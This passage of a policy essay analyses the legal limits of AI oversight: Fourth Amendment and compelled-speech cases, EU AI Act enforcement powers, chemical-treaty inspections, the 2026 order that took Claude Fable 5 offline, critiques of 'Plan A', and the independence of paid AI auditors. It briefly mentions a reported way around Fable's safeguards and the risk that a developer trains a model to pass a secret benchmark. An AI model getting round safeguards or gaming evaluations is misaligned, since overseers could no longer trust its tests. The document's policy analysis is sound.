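| *Patel* | The provider must be able to contest the demand before it faces a penalty | The same | Outside closely regulated industries, officials may not punish an owner for insisting on a warrant |
| *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* | Probably no protection for the customer | Probably a search of the customer's data | Relevant if inspectors copy customers' files |

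A cloud provider has rights in its own records, even where its customers have none. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb to hand over monthly data on its hosts. He found that the company had a privacy interest in the records and that the city was demanding far too many of them. But in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. A monthly report on a cloud company's few largest customers looks more like the bank rule. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have required identity checks for accounts of any size, was closer to the Airbnb law. A high threshold therefore makes a reporting rule less intrusive and easier to defend in court.

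### Lu's line between figures and content

The fullest argument about AI and these doctrines comes from Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a note that Lisa Lu wrote as a law student at Stanford for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. She concludes that the government may demand objective usage figures from cloud companies but probably may not make them open encrypted data or build tools to decrypt it. Her argument has four main steps:

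1. A cloud company records how much computing each customer buys for its own business purposes, much as a telephone company records dialled numbers. The third-party doctrine therefore leaves these figures unprotected.
2. Customers who encrypt their training data, or process it in sealed hardware that the provider cannot read, show that they expect privacy. Courts should find that expectation reasonable.
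3. A provider that searches this data only because a law tells it to is acting as the government's agent, so the Fourth Amendment applies to the search.
4. If the provider has to write decryption software first, the law compels speech, because code can be speech and this code would contradict the company's promises to its customers.

The third step rests on cases about images of child abuse. American law requires online companies to report such images if they find them, but not to look for them. Courts have therefore treated Google's own scanning as a private search. Lu infers that a cloud company would not become a government agent if it had to report only the dangerous training runs it knew about, but might if it had to scan customers' data for them. But a provider that cannot see into its customers' work will know of very few dangerous runs. Lu accepts that compute monitoring will be less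 useful if regulators receive less information.

Appeals courts have split two to two on whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a program has flagged but no employee has looked at. A law requiring an AI company's software to report suspicious chats to the police would raise the same question, and courts would also have to decide whether the software was acting for the company or the government.

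The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create a right to privacy, because encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the police from translating. Lu answers that an encryption key shuts other people out as a lock does. She could now argue for protection more easily from *Chatrie*, decided after she wrote, because the majority's examples of protected files did not depend on encryption. But Chatrie was a private individual, and the Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. It said that an agency may demand a company's records if it has legal authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the records are relevant.

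An agency could use that power to ask the developer for its training data without involving the cloud company. The developer has the key, so nobody would need to break the encryption. Lu focuses on what the government may get from cloud companies and omits the business-inspection cases, under which a search can be lawful without any suspicion of crime. Her conclusion is convincing when applied to bulk access to customers' data without a judge's approval, but much weaker when applied to a demand to one developer about one large training run.

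The fourth step is the most doubtful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, withdrew the best-known decision holding that code is speech. Another appeals court protected encryption code, but that case involved a professor who wanted to publish it. Nobody outside a cloud company would read its decryption tool, so it is hard to see what the company would be saying, or to whom. Lu replies that encryption expresses a company's views on privacy and that a forced backdoor would make it a hypocrite. But a company could tell its customers it was acting under orders, unless the law also imposed secrecy. Her argument would also cast doubt on a 1994 statute that requires telephone companies to build their networks so they can carry out lawful wiretaps.

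In 2016, the courts came close to deciding whether the Constitution bars the government from forcing a company to build a backdoor, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to get into a gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, and the case ended without a final ruling. Opponents cannot count on a judge to find backdoors unconstitutional, so they may have to persuade legislators that the tools are dangerous.

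The argument also gives foreigners little protection. The Commerce Department's draft rule, one of Lu's main examples, concerned foreign customers. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit allowed the government to collect a foreigner's emails from American servers without a warrant because he was abroad. A Malaysian company that rents American chips probably could not rely on the Fourth Amendment to keep its training data private.

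### Making a company speak

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies use it to resist disclosure laws. Courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech, so the government must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. The exception for commercial disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

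Reporting a number of chip-hours easily passes this test, but stating that a customer's model could help hackers may not, because the cloud company would have to guess what the model can do and which uses count as malicious. Lu therefore thinks courts might apply a stricter standard to part of the 2024 draft rule.

Courts may block a disclosure law that requires companies to report more than facts, as in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about them. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports would force companies to state opinions on contested political questions, and that this part of the law probably failed strict scrutiny. California later agreed not to enforce it.

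On 9 November 2026, the same court allowed some climate disclosure duties and blocked others, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). California may for now require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and upheld the duty under intermediate scrutiny, a test between *Zauderer*'s and strict scrutiny. But it found that California probably may not make companies report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains, because those result from other people's conduct. It also blocked a duty to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, which it thought would compel subjective and ideological assessments.

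This is mixed news for AI rules. A developer's count of its own training compute resembles a factory's count of its own emissions. A cloud company's report on its customers' training runs describes other people's conduct, as the supply-chain figures do, but the company already has the data and would send it only to officials. The frameworks published under SB 53 are the most vulnerable to challenge, because identifying a "catastrophic risk" requires as much judgement as identifying a "climate-related financial risk". California could answer that developers describe only their own products and precautions, and that the law doesn't tell them what to conclude. A challenge to New York's RAISE Act would go to a different appeals court, which need not follow the Ninth Circuit.

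The first big test for AI concerns a different Californian law, AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data, including the datasets' sources, owners and approximate size, and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and told the court in January 2026 that the law would "eviscerate" trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The company argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took property without compensation.

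Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law was constitutional.

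xAI appealed, and California replied that the summaries help consumers choose between products and are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute, which litigates for free speech, filed a brief arguing that the public needs greater transparency about these systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). At the hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's decisions on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

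xAI's property claim could matter more for stronger laws than for this one. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in pesticide test data are property. If the government had promised confidentiality when a company submitted its data, publishing the data later could require compensation. If the company knew the rules and still chose to apply for registration, it had no such claim. Plan A's "total research transparency" would publish algorithms that companies had developed in secret, often at great expense. American developers would have a serious claim for compensation for the existing ones and a weaker claim for those they developed after the law took effect.

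### What the European Commission may demand

The EU relies less on a judge's approval beforehand and more on written limits and review afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Its AI Office can take increasingly intrusive steps:

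1. It can require a developer to supply documents and information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the developer has to provide, and set a deadline.
2. If that information is not enough to assess compliance, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's ordinary software interface or by other means, including access to source code.
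3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million for each violation. The Commission can fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. Its officials must also protect trade secrets.

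The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine, and older competition cases suggest how it might limit the Commission's questions. In 2016 it annulled a demand that the German company HeidelbergCement provide information, because the Commission had asked a huge number of questions and explained its suspicions only vaguely. In *Orkem* (1989) it held that the Commission may compel a company to hand over facts and documents but not to admit that it broke the law. But a company that sues normally has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the demand, whereas *Patel* gives an American hotel the chance of a review before it has to comply.

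The EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no power to enter buildings. But if a company makes both a model and a product based on it, such as a chatbot, the Act as adopted in 2024 also gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over the product. Those powers can include unannounced visits, so a data-centre inspection is more likely than one would think from the model rules alone.

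The European approach suits a regulator that needs to understand a model, since officials can ask follow-up questions and run their own tests. It also gives the Commission wide discretion, because the Commission itself asks the questions, judges the answers and sets the fine, and the courts usually become involved only later. American law offers earlier protection against a search, but federal agencies have no comparable general power to demand a model for testing.

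### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to reconcile foreign inspections with trade secrets and the Fourth Amendment. A company that makes pesticides may have equipment that could also make nerve gas, and its owner doesn't want a competitor's country to learn the company's methods. The treaty's inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to industrial sites.

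A member state that suspects cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected country then negotiates what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking for particular banned or restricted substances, or let the inspectors choose a random sample of buildings to inspect. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is happening there.

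The treaty lets the inspected country take account of its constitutional duties on property and searches. When the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required warrants for American sites whose owners refused consent. Routine inspections of those sites need an administrative warrant, similar to the kind in *Barlow's*, while challenge inspections need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The Senate also forbade transferring samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories.

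Many of these ideas apply to AI. Running an agreed test inside a sealed computer is like checking a sample for one substance, and re-running random segments of a training log is like choosing buildings at random. A rule that model weights never leave the country would be like the Senate's rule on samples. An administrative warrant would cover routine visits to registered data centres, where inspectors could check chips, wiring and power meters with the screens turned off.

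The chemical treaty's inspection timetable would work badly for AI. A country can have 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, five days in all. Chemical traces are hard to remove completely in that time, and inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. An AI developer could send a model with a trillion one-byte weights off-site over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, then delete the original. An AI agreement would therefore need tamper-proof logs or network taps in place before anyone suspected cheating, which means continuous monitoring, whereas the chemical treaty often relies on occasional visits.

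Chemical inspectors also have a list of substances to test for, but no such list exists for dangerous abilities in a model. Managed access would therefore work better for enforcing a limit on training compute than for enforcing a ban on "dangerous" AI.

Challenge inspections are the part of the chemical weapons treaty that most resembles an agreement between rivals, but they are also the least tested, because no country requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century. If China suspected a hidden American training run from its own spying and would not reveal its evidence, an American judge might find no probable cause and refuse a warrant for the inspection. American courts do not let a treaty override the Constitution, so the agreement would have to specify what the United States must offer China instead.

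## Government discretion and the abuse of monitoring powers

Courts limit how officials may obtain information, but they have less control over what officials do once they have it. A critic could accept every register, inspection and network tap described so far and still distrust the officials in charge of them. Such a critic thinks the danger depends more on how freely a government can act than on what it can see.

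An official has discretion when the law lets her choose whether to act, against whom, or how severely. For example, a tax office has no discretion over a $100 late fee if it must charge every late filer, but it has some if it may waive the fee. Every government needs some discretion, but discretion becomes arbitrary power when no rule, court or vote effectively checks how officials use it.

### The case for supervisors

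Fixed rules cover only the dangers their drafters foresaw. California's definition of a reportable incident, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a paper for the research organisation GovAI, argues that public servants with discretion could deal with such gaps. He takes bank supervision as his model.

Wills would start with a law that bans certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. The developer would then send regular reports on its work, precautions and test results. Supervisors could also read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes to a model or,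 in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

This would suit a field in which the worst risks are still speculative. Officials could learn about models that a company uses only in-house, and wait to write detailed rules until they knew which rules they needed. It also answers part of Hayek's objection, because supervisors who regularly talk to a company's engineers know far more about its work than a legislature does.

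Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, that supervisors may defer too much to companies that pay better than the government, and that their remit may grow. Supervisors' files would also attract hackers. He thinks careful design and good staff can limit these problems. He counts it as an advantage that a company can expect lighter treatment if it is open with its supervisor. But this may also create the problem that is hardest to design away, because a supervisor who wants political favours can offer much the same bargain, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

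His scheme also assumes a statute that specifies whom officials supervise and why. In 2026 the American government used strong powers over AI companies without such a statute, so that year's events test discretion under much worse conditions than he proposes.

### Who switched off Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in America, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched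 both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two legal grounds. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, the department's export regulations, lets it require a licence where a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries while the order covered foreigners from every country.

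The order also treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export-control bureau had said that using software remotely was not an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical, because users never see a model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

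The letter did not describe the danger, and nobody outside the dispute could judge the evidence. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials told it verbally about a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published nothing to contradict it.

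In a letter dated 18 June and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked who would make that decision and whether unrestricted models had the same ability. At a hearing the following month, reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. He also said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick could therefore withdraw a product worldwide with fewer checks than his department applies to an ordinary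 export licence.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 entirely, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW reports that in exchange Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026), a standard that appears in neither of his legal grounds.

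The best defence of the order is that it was fast. If the flaw had given criminals the models' full hacking abilities, a week of hearings could have allowed great harm. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that one official told Axios the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Wills wants officials to have room for judgement in such a case, but the supervisors he proposes would also have milder remedies, such as requiring a repair. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the episode on the lack of proportionate remedies and of a trusted process for evaluating models. The order did not depend on any of the monitoring that critics of Plan A fear, so the abuse of power they worry about can happen without it.

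### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other partners receive them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Officials also help choose which partners get early access, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* finds no criteria for that choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such moves could "open the door to potential weaponization"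 against companies in conflict with the administration.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the details of the framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare on 13 October, that the framework was still not public. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

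The description fits because the government has shown what it can do to a company that stays outside the voluntary process. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It described this as a short-term step.

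Keeping the benchmark's questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an enemy could learn what worries the NSA. Those risks do not justify secrecy about the rules on who must submit a model or how long officials may delay it. A licensing statute would at least give a rejected company a decision to challenge in court, which a company that complies with an informal request does not have.

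### The Pentagon's label and the testing centre

The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow certain uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance. According to Tom's Hardware, the label came shortly before the preview of Mythos in April and bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. The government is free to buy from someone else if it dislikes a supplier's terms, and a general may reasonably object to a company deciding what the army can do. But the label also put pressure on Anthropic through its other customers.

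Anthropic sued. A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* says a federal judge found that the label was probably illegal retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. The finding was not a final ruling, and the litigation was still unresolved in June.

This episode gives civil libertarians more reason to worry than any other event of 2026. Anthropic declined to help the state watch the public, and the state punished it using a power meant for protecting military supplies. Such refusals can be a useful check on surveillance, particularly where the law does not yet address the technology. If a supervisor had been able to delay Anthropic's next model, the administration could have applied the same pressure less visibly, and the matter might never have reached a judge.

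The last case concerns the people who test models for the government. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department and is apparently the body, since renamed, that Kessler had credited with assessing models for the government.

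The report relies on unnamed sources, and the request does not prove that anyone changed a test result. The president's staff have a legitimate interest in hearing early about a dangerous model. However, informal reports may leave no record of what the White House asked for. If the centre then finds a critic's model dangerous or an ally's model safe, others will have less reason to believe the finding. The centre's independence evidently depended on nobody making such a request, which is weak protection for the evidence behind decisions like the one on Fable.

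### Krier's objection to Plan A

Plan A would give governments much better tools than an export letter. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, quotes at length from a critique by Krier, who once worked for the British government. His objection to its concentration of power runs as follows:

1. The machinery of the state, more often than commerce, made the horrors of the past possible.
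2. Plan A would build more of that machinery, including taps on data centres and a means of shutting down 90 per cent of training compute.
3. Its verification system is designed to detect cheating on the agreement and does little to prevent governments from abusing it.
4. Moving power from AI companies to governments therefore only changes who can abuse it.

The authors reply that Krier underestimates how much power governments already have. A president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, or destroy its income by blocking its models with export controls, and the government can already see into data centres. They argue that taps would spread power by letting the public and other countries see what only Washington can see now.

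The Fable order bears out their point about export controls. It also suggests that openness would help, since independent researchers with access to the evidence could have said whether Fable's flaw was unusual. But officials may still find a legal power awkward to use. Lutnick had to stretch a regulation, and within two weeks Anthropic had protested in public, members of Congress had demanded answers and a customer had gone to court. Officials would meet less resistance if they already had taps in every large data centre and a treaty required them to use those taps.

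Openness would also cover only part of what governments see. Under Plan A, research records would be public, but users' conversations could not be published without destroying their privacy. Citizens could therefore check how a company trained its model, but not whose messages officials had read. Krier also doubts that the Chinese state would let the public see what its regulators are doing and why.

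Plan A also leaves governments largely free to choose what to ban. The critic 1a3orn cites a 2031 episode in the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. 1a3orn objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. The AI Futures Project replies that it debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and thinks even this arrangement improves on the present one. That may be true for relations between the two countries, but a company that lost years of research in the bargain would have no rule to appeal to.

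### Dropping the privacy rules

Plan A has elaborate arrangements that deter either country from leaving the agreement by letting each cripple the other's chips. 1a3orn's most damaging point is that nothing similar makes either country respect users' privacy by upholding zero data retention. 1a3orn calls the privacy rules "completely detachable" and expects governments to drop them.

The two parts of the plan differ in who has a reason to enforce them. If China hid a training run, the United States would feel threatened and might retaliate. If China read its own citizens' conversations with chatbots, the United States would lose little, and the citizens who were harmed would not be parties to the deal. The same would be true if the United States read its own citizens' conversations.

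Another participant in the discussion extends this to every plan that tries to control AI while spreading power. For any such plan, the participant argues, there is a similar one that leaves the power with the governments and companies carrying it out, and they would rationally prefer it. The participant asks, for example, why China would agree to Plan A and not to Plan A without zero data retention. The AI Futures Project answers that governments could also turn authoritarian under the rival plans, and asks whether 1a3orn knows how to stop them. That is a fair question, but if a plan doesn't give a government taps, the government must install them before it can misuse them, and people may notice and object.

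Still, the argument is too pessimistic about democracies, because it treats each government as a single actor. Legislators who may soon be in opposition have good reason to restrict what the next government can do. They could write the law so that the legal authority for the taps ends if anyone repeals or suspends zero data retention. A later legislature could remove that link, but only by a public vote. This safeguard would not protect people in a country without an independent legislature.

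### Which safeguards would help

*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, lists cases in which democratic checks on surveillance failed. In Britain and France, laws on bulk interception kept oversight bodies from inspecting the raw data. Legislators learned about a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and an American system for scoring air travellers only after leaks. Barez and colleagues chose these cases to support their argument, so the list does not show how often such checks succeed. Still, the failures are a good reason to ask how a determined government would get around each safeguard.

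The June order disclaimed licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department blocked two models under a different law. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. A statute on dangerous models is the obvious starting point, and it should therefore forbid officials to use export or procurement powers for the same purpose. It should probably also include a short emergency power, so that officials have less reason to look for a way around it.

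Published criteria would make it harder to single out one company. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control showing all developers which technical thresholds concern it. Anthropic could then have pointed to rival models with the same abilities and demanded equal treatment. Wills's worry about rigid rules still matters, but it applies more to rules about what supervisors may ask than to rules about what they may ban. A pointless question wastes some of a company's time, whereas a mistaken ban may deprive millions of people of a product, so it makes sense to give supervisors wide discretion over questions and much less over bans.

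Court review came too late to matter in the Fable case. The customer sued eleven days after the order, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic complied and negotiated, as companies that need an agency's goodwill often do. The law could make every such order lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirms it, so that review doesn't depend on a company suing. The judge could see secret evidence in private if necessary. Under this rule, the government would have had to persuade a judge by 26 June to keep the Fable order in force. Judges are better at deciding whether officials followed the law than whether a model is dangerous, so they would need their own technical advisers.

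The leaders of an independent agency would serve fixed terms and the president could not dismiss them at will, though lawyers dispute how far the American constitution allows this. The report about the testing centre suggests that formal independence is not enough. Congress could also require the agency's staff to record every contact with the White House about a particular company. However, independence makes an agency less accountable to voters, and may leave it more open to influence from the industry it supervises.

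Purpose limits would forbid officials to use information from AI monitoring for any purpose other than the one it was collected for. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for attempts to get around its safeguards, and the police might want those records for unrelated reasons. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups want the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, which would let companies and federal police exchange more information about citizens. Supporters point out that other vital sectors now depend on AI, but Boguslaw's unnamed sources say the designation would mainly increase surveillance of AI's critics. Purpose limits are weak against secret use, because a defendant may never learn where a tip came from. Where a power meter or a wiring limit is enough, it protects people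 better because it doesn't collect their messages.

Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a power, with mixed results. Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702, a 2008 law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. But in 2020 it did not renew Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An expiry date on AI monitoring would also have to require removing the equipment, because a later government could switch on any taps left in place.

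Under shared control, several bodies must approve an order before it takes effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that three bodies must agree to halt a data centre, and that each would approve an abusive order one time in ten. If they decide independently, an abusive order will get through one time in a thousand. If the same party controls all three, it may get through one time in ten, so adding approvers helps little unless they are independent. Shared control also blocks some justified orders. If each body independently approves a justified order nine times in ten, all three will approve it only 73 per cent of the time. Plan A does not share control in this sense, since either government could halt the chips without the other's consent.

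Public logs would let outsiders see that officials had used a power. If each entry included a hash of the one before, nobody could delete or alter an old entry without leaving a mismatch. Barez and colleagues favour such logs, which journalists and campaigners could check, but admit that the technology is still brittle. The public learned of the Fable order because Anthropic announced it the same day, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A smaller company might have kept quiet. A log could show within a day that an order existed, with sensitive details withheld for a fixed period. But it would record only formal acts, so it would miss informal requests, such as an official phoning a company to ask for a favour.

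## Auditors, liability and resilience as ways to need less state

People who distrust officials with monitoring powers could look to three other ways of making AI safer. Private auditors could check developers in place of government inspectors. Courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause, and insurers could charge careless ones more. Society could also worry less about who builds which model and invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. All three approaches depend on someone having the right information, which the developer often has first.

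| Route | What someone must know | Who knows it now | If the developer refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private audit | Whether models and precautions are as safe as the developer claims | The developer, and any auditor it lets in | Nothing happens, unless a law requires the audit |
| Liability | Who caused the harm, and what care would have prevented it | Mostly the developer | A court can order disclosure, usually after the harm |
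| Insurance | How likely a loss is, and how large | For the worst losses, nobody | The insurer can refuse cover, and the developer can go without |
| Resilience | Which dangers are coming, and how soon | The developer first, then whoever is attacked | Defenders can still prepare, but with less warning |

### California's voluntary auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

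AB 1405 and SB 813 still let the AI industry assess itself, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, said that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Under the final text of SB 813, no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency had until 2028 to publish its criteria for these organisations, but Newsom has since ordered it to do so by 1 May 2027 and to finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026).

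The state would also learn little from an audit. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives the company a signed report of the results, any deficiencies, and any gaps in the auditor's access. The law does not require anyone to publish that report or send it to officials. Verification organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but on their own methods, governance and funding. If an auditor found a dangerous model and the company ignored the warning, officials might never hear of it. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report that their firm broke the auditing rules, but not if they report a danger at the client.

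The main reason for a company to volunteer for an audit is the prospect of a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the phrase unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a company that was told of deficiencies and did nothing about them. Careful companies therefore have more reason to order an audit than careless ones, even though auditing the careless ones would do more for public safety.

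An early draft of the bill offered developers a bigger reward for certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. More companies would probably have sought certification, but they would also have had a strong incentive to choose a lenient certifier. The legislature was probably right to drop the idea, at least until auditors have a record that courts can judge.

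California has twice come close to requiring audits, but they remain voluntary there. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an independent audit every year and let the attorney general see the unredacted report, according to LegiPlex. SB 53 at first required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028.

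### Who pays the auditor

Both California laws let companies pay their auditors. SB 813 allows reasonable market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work and from seeking a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law allows it the day the audit ends.

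An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can go wrong when factories hire and pay their own auditors. Private auditors there measured the factories' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) left about half of 473 factories under this system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

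Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to wrongly pass a factory, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which reform mattered most. It also took place where the law required audits and the regulator could punish a factory that failed one.

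AI auditors may face even more pressure, because they have so few possible clients. An auditor with five equal customers loses a fifth of its income if it offends one. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. Even a non-profit such as METR can face this pressure, because an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill also loses access to its models.

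In November, the experts Newsom appointed proposed that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider letting officials assign auditors to companies. They also suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service. A surcharge makes sense if audits are compulsory, but under the present laws it would discourage companies from volunteering for them.

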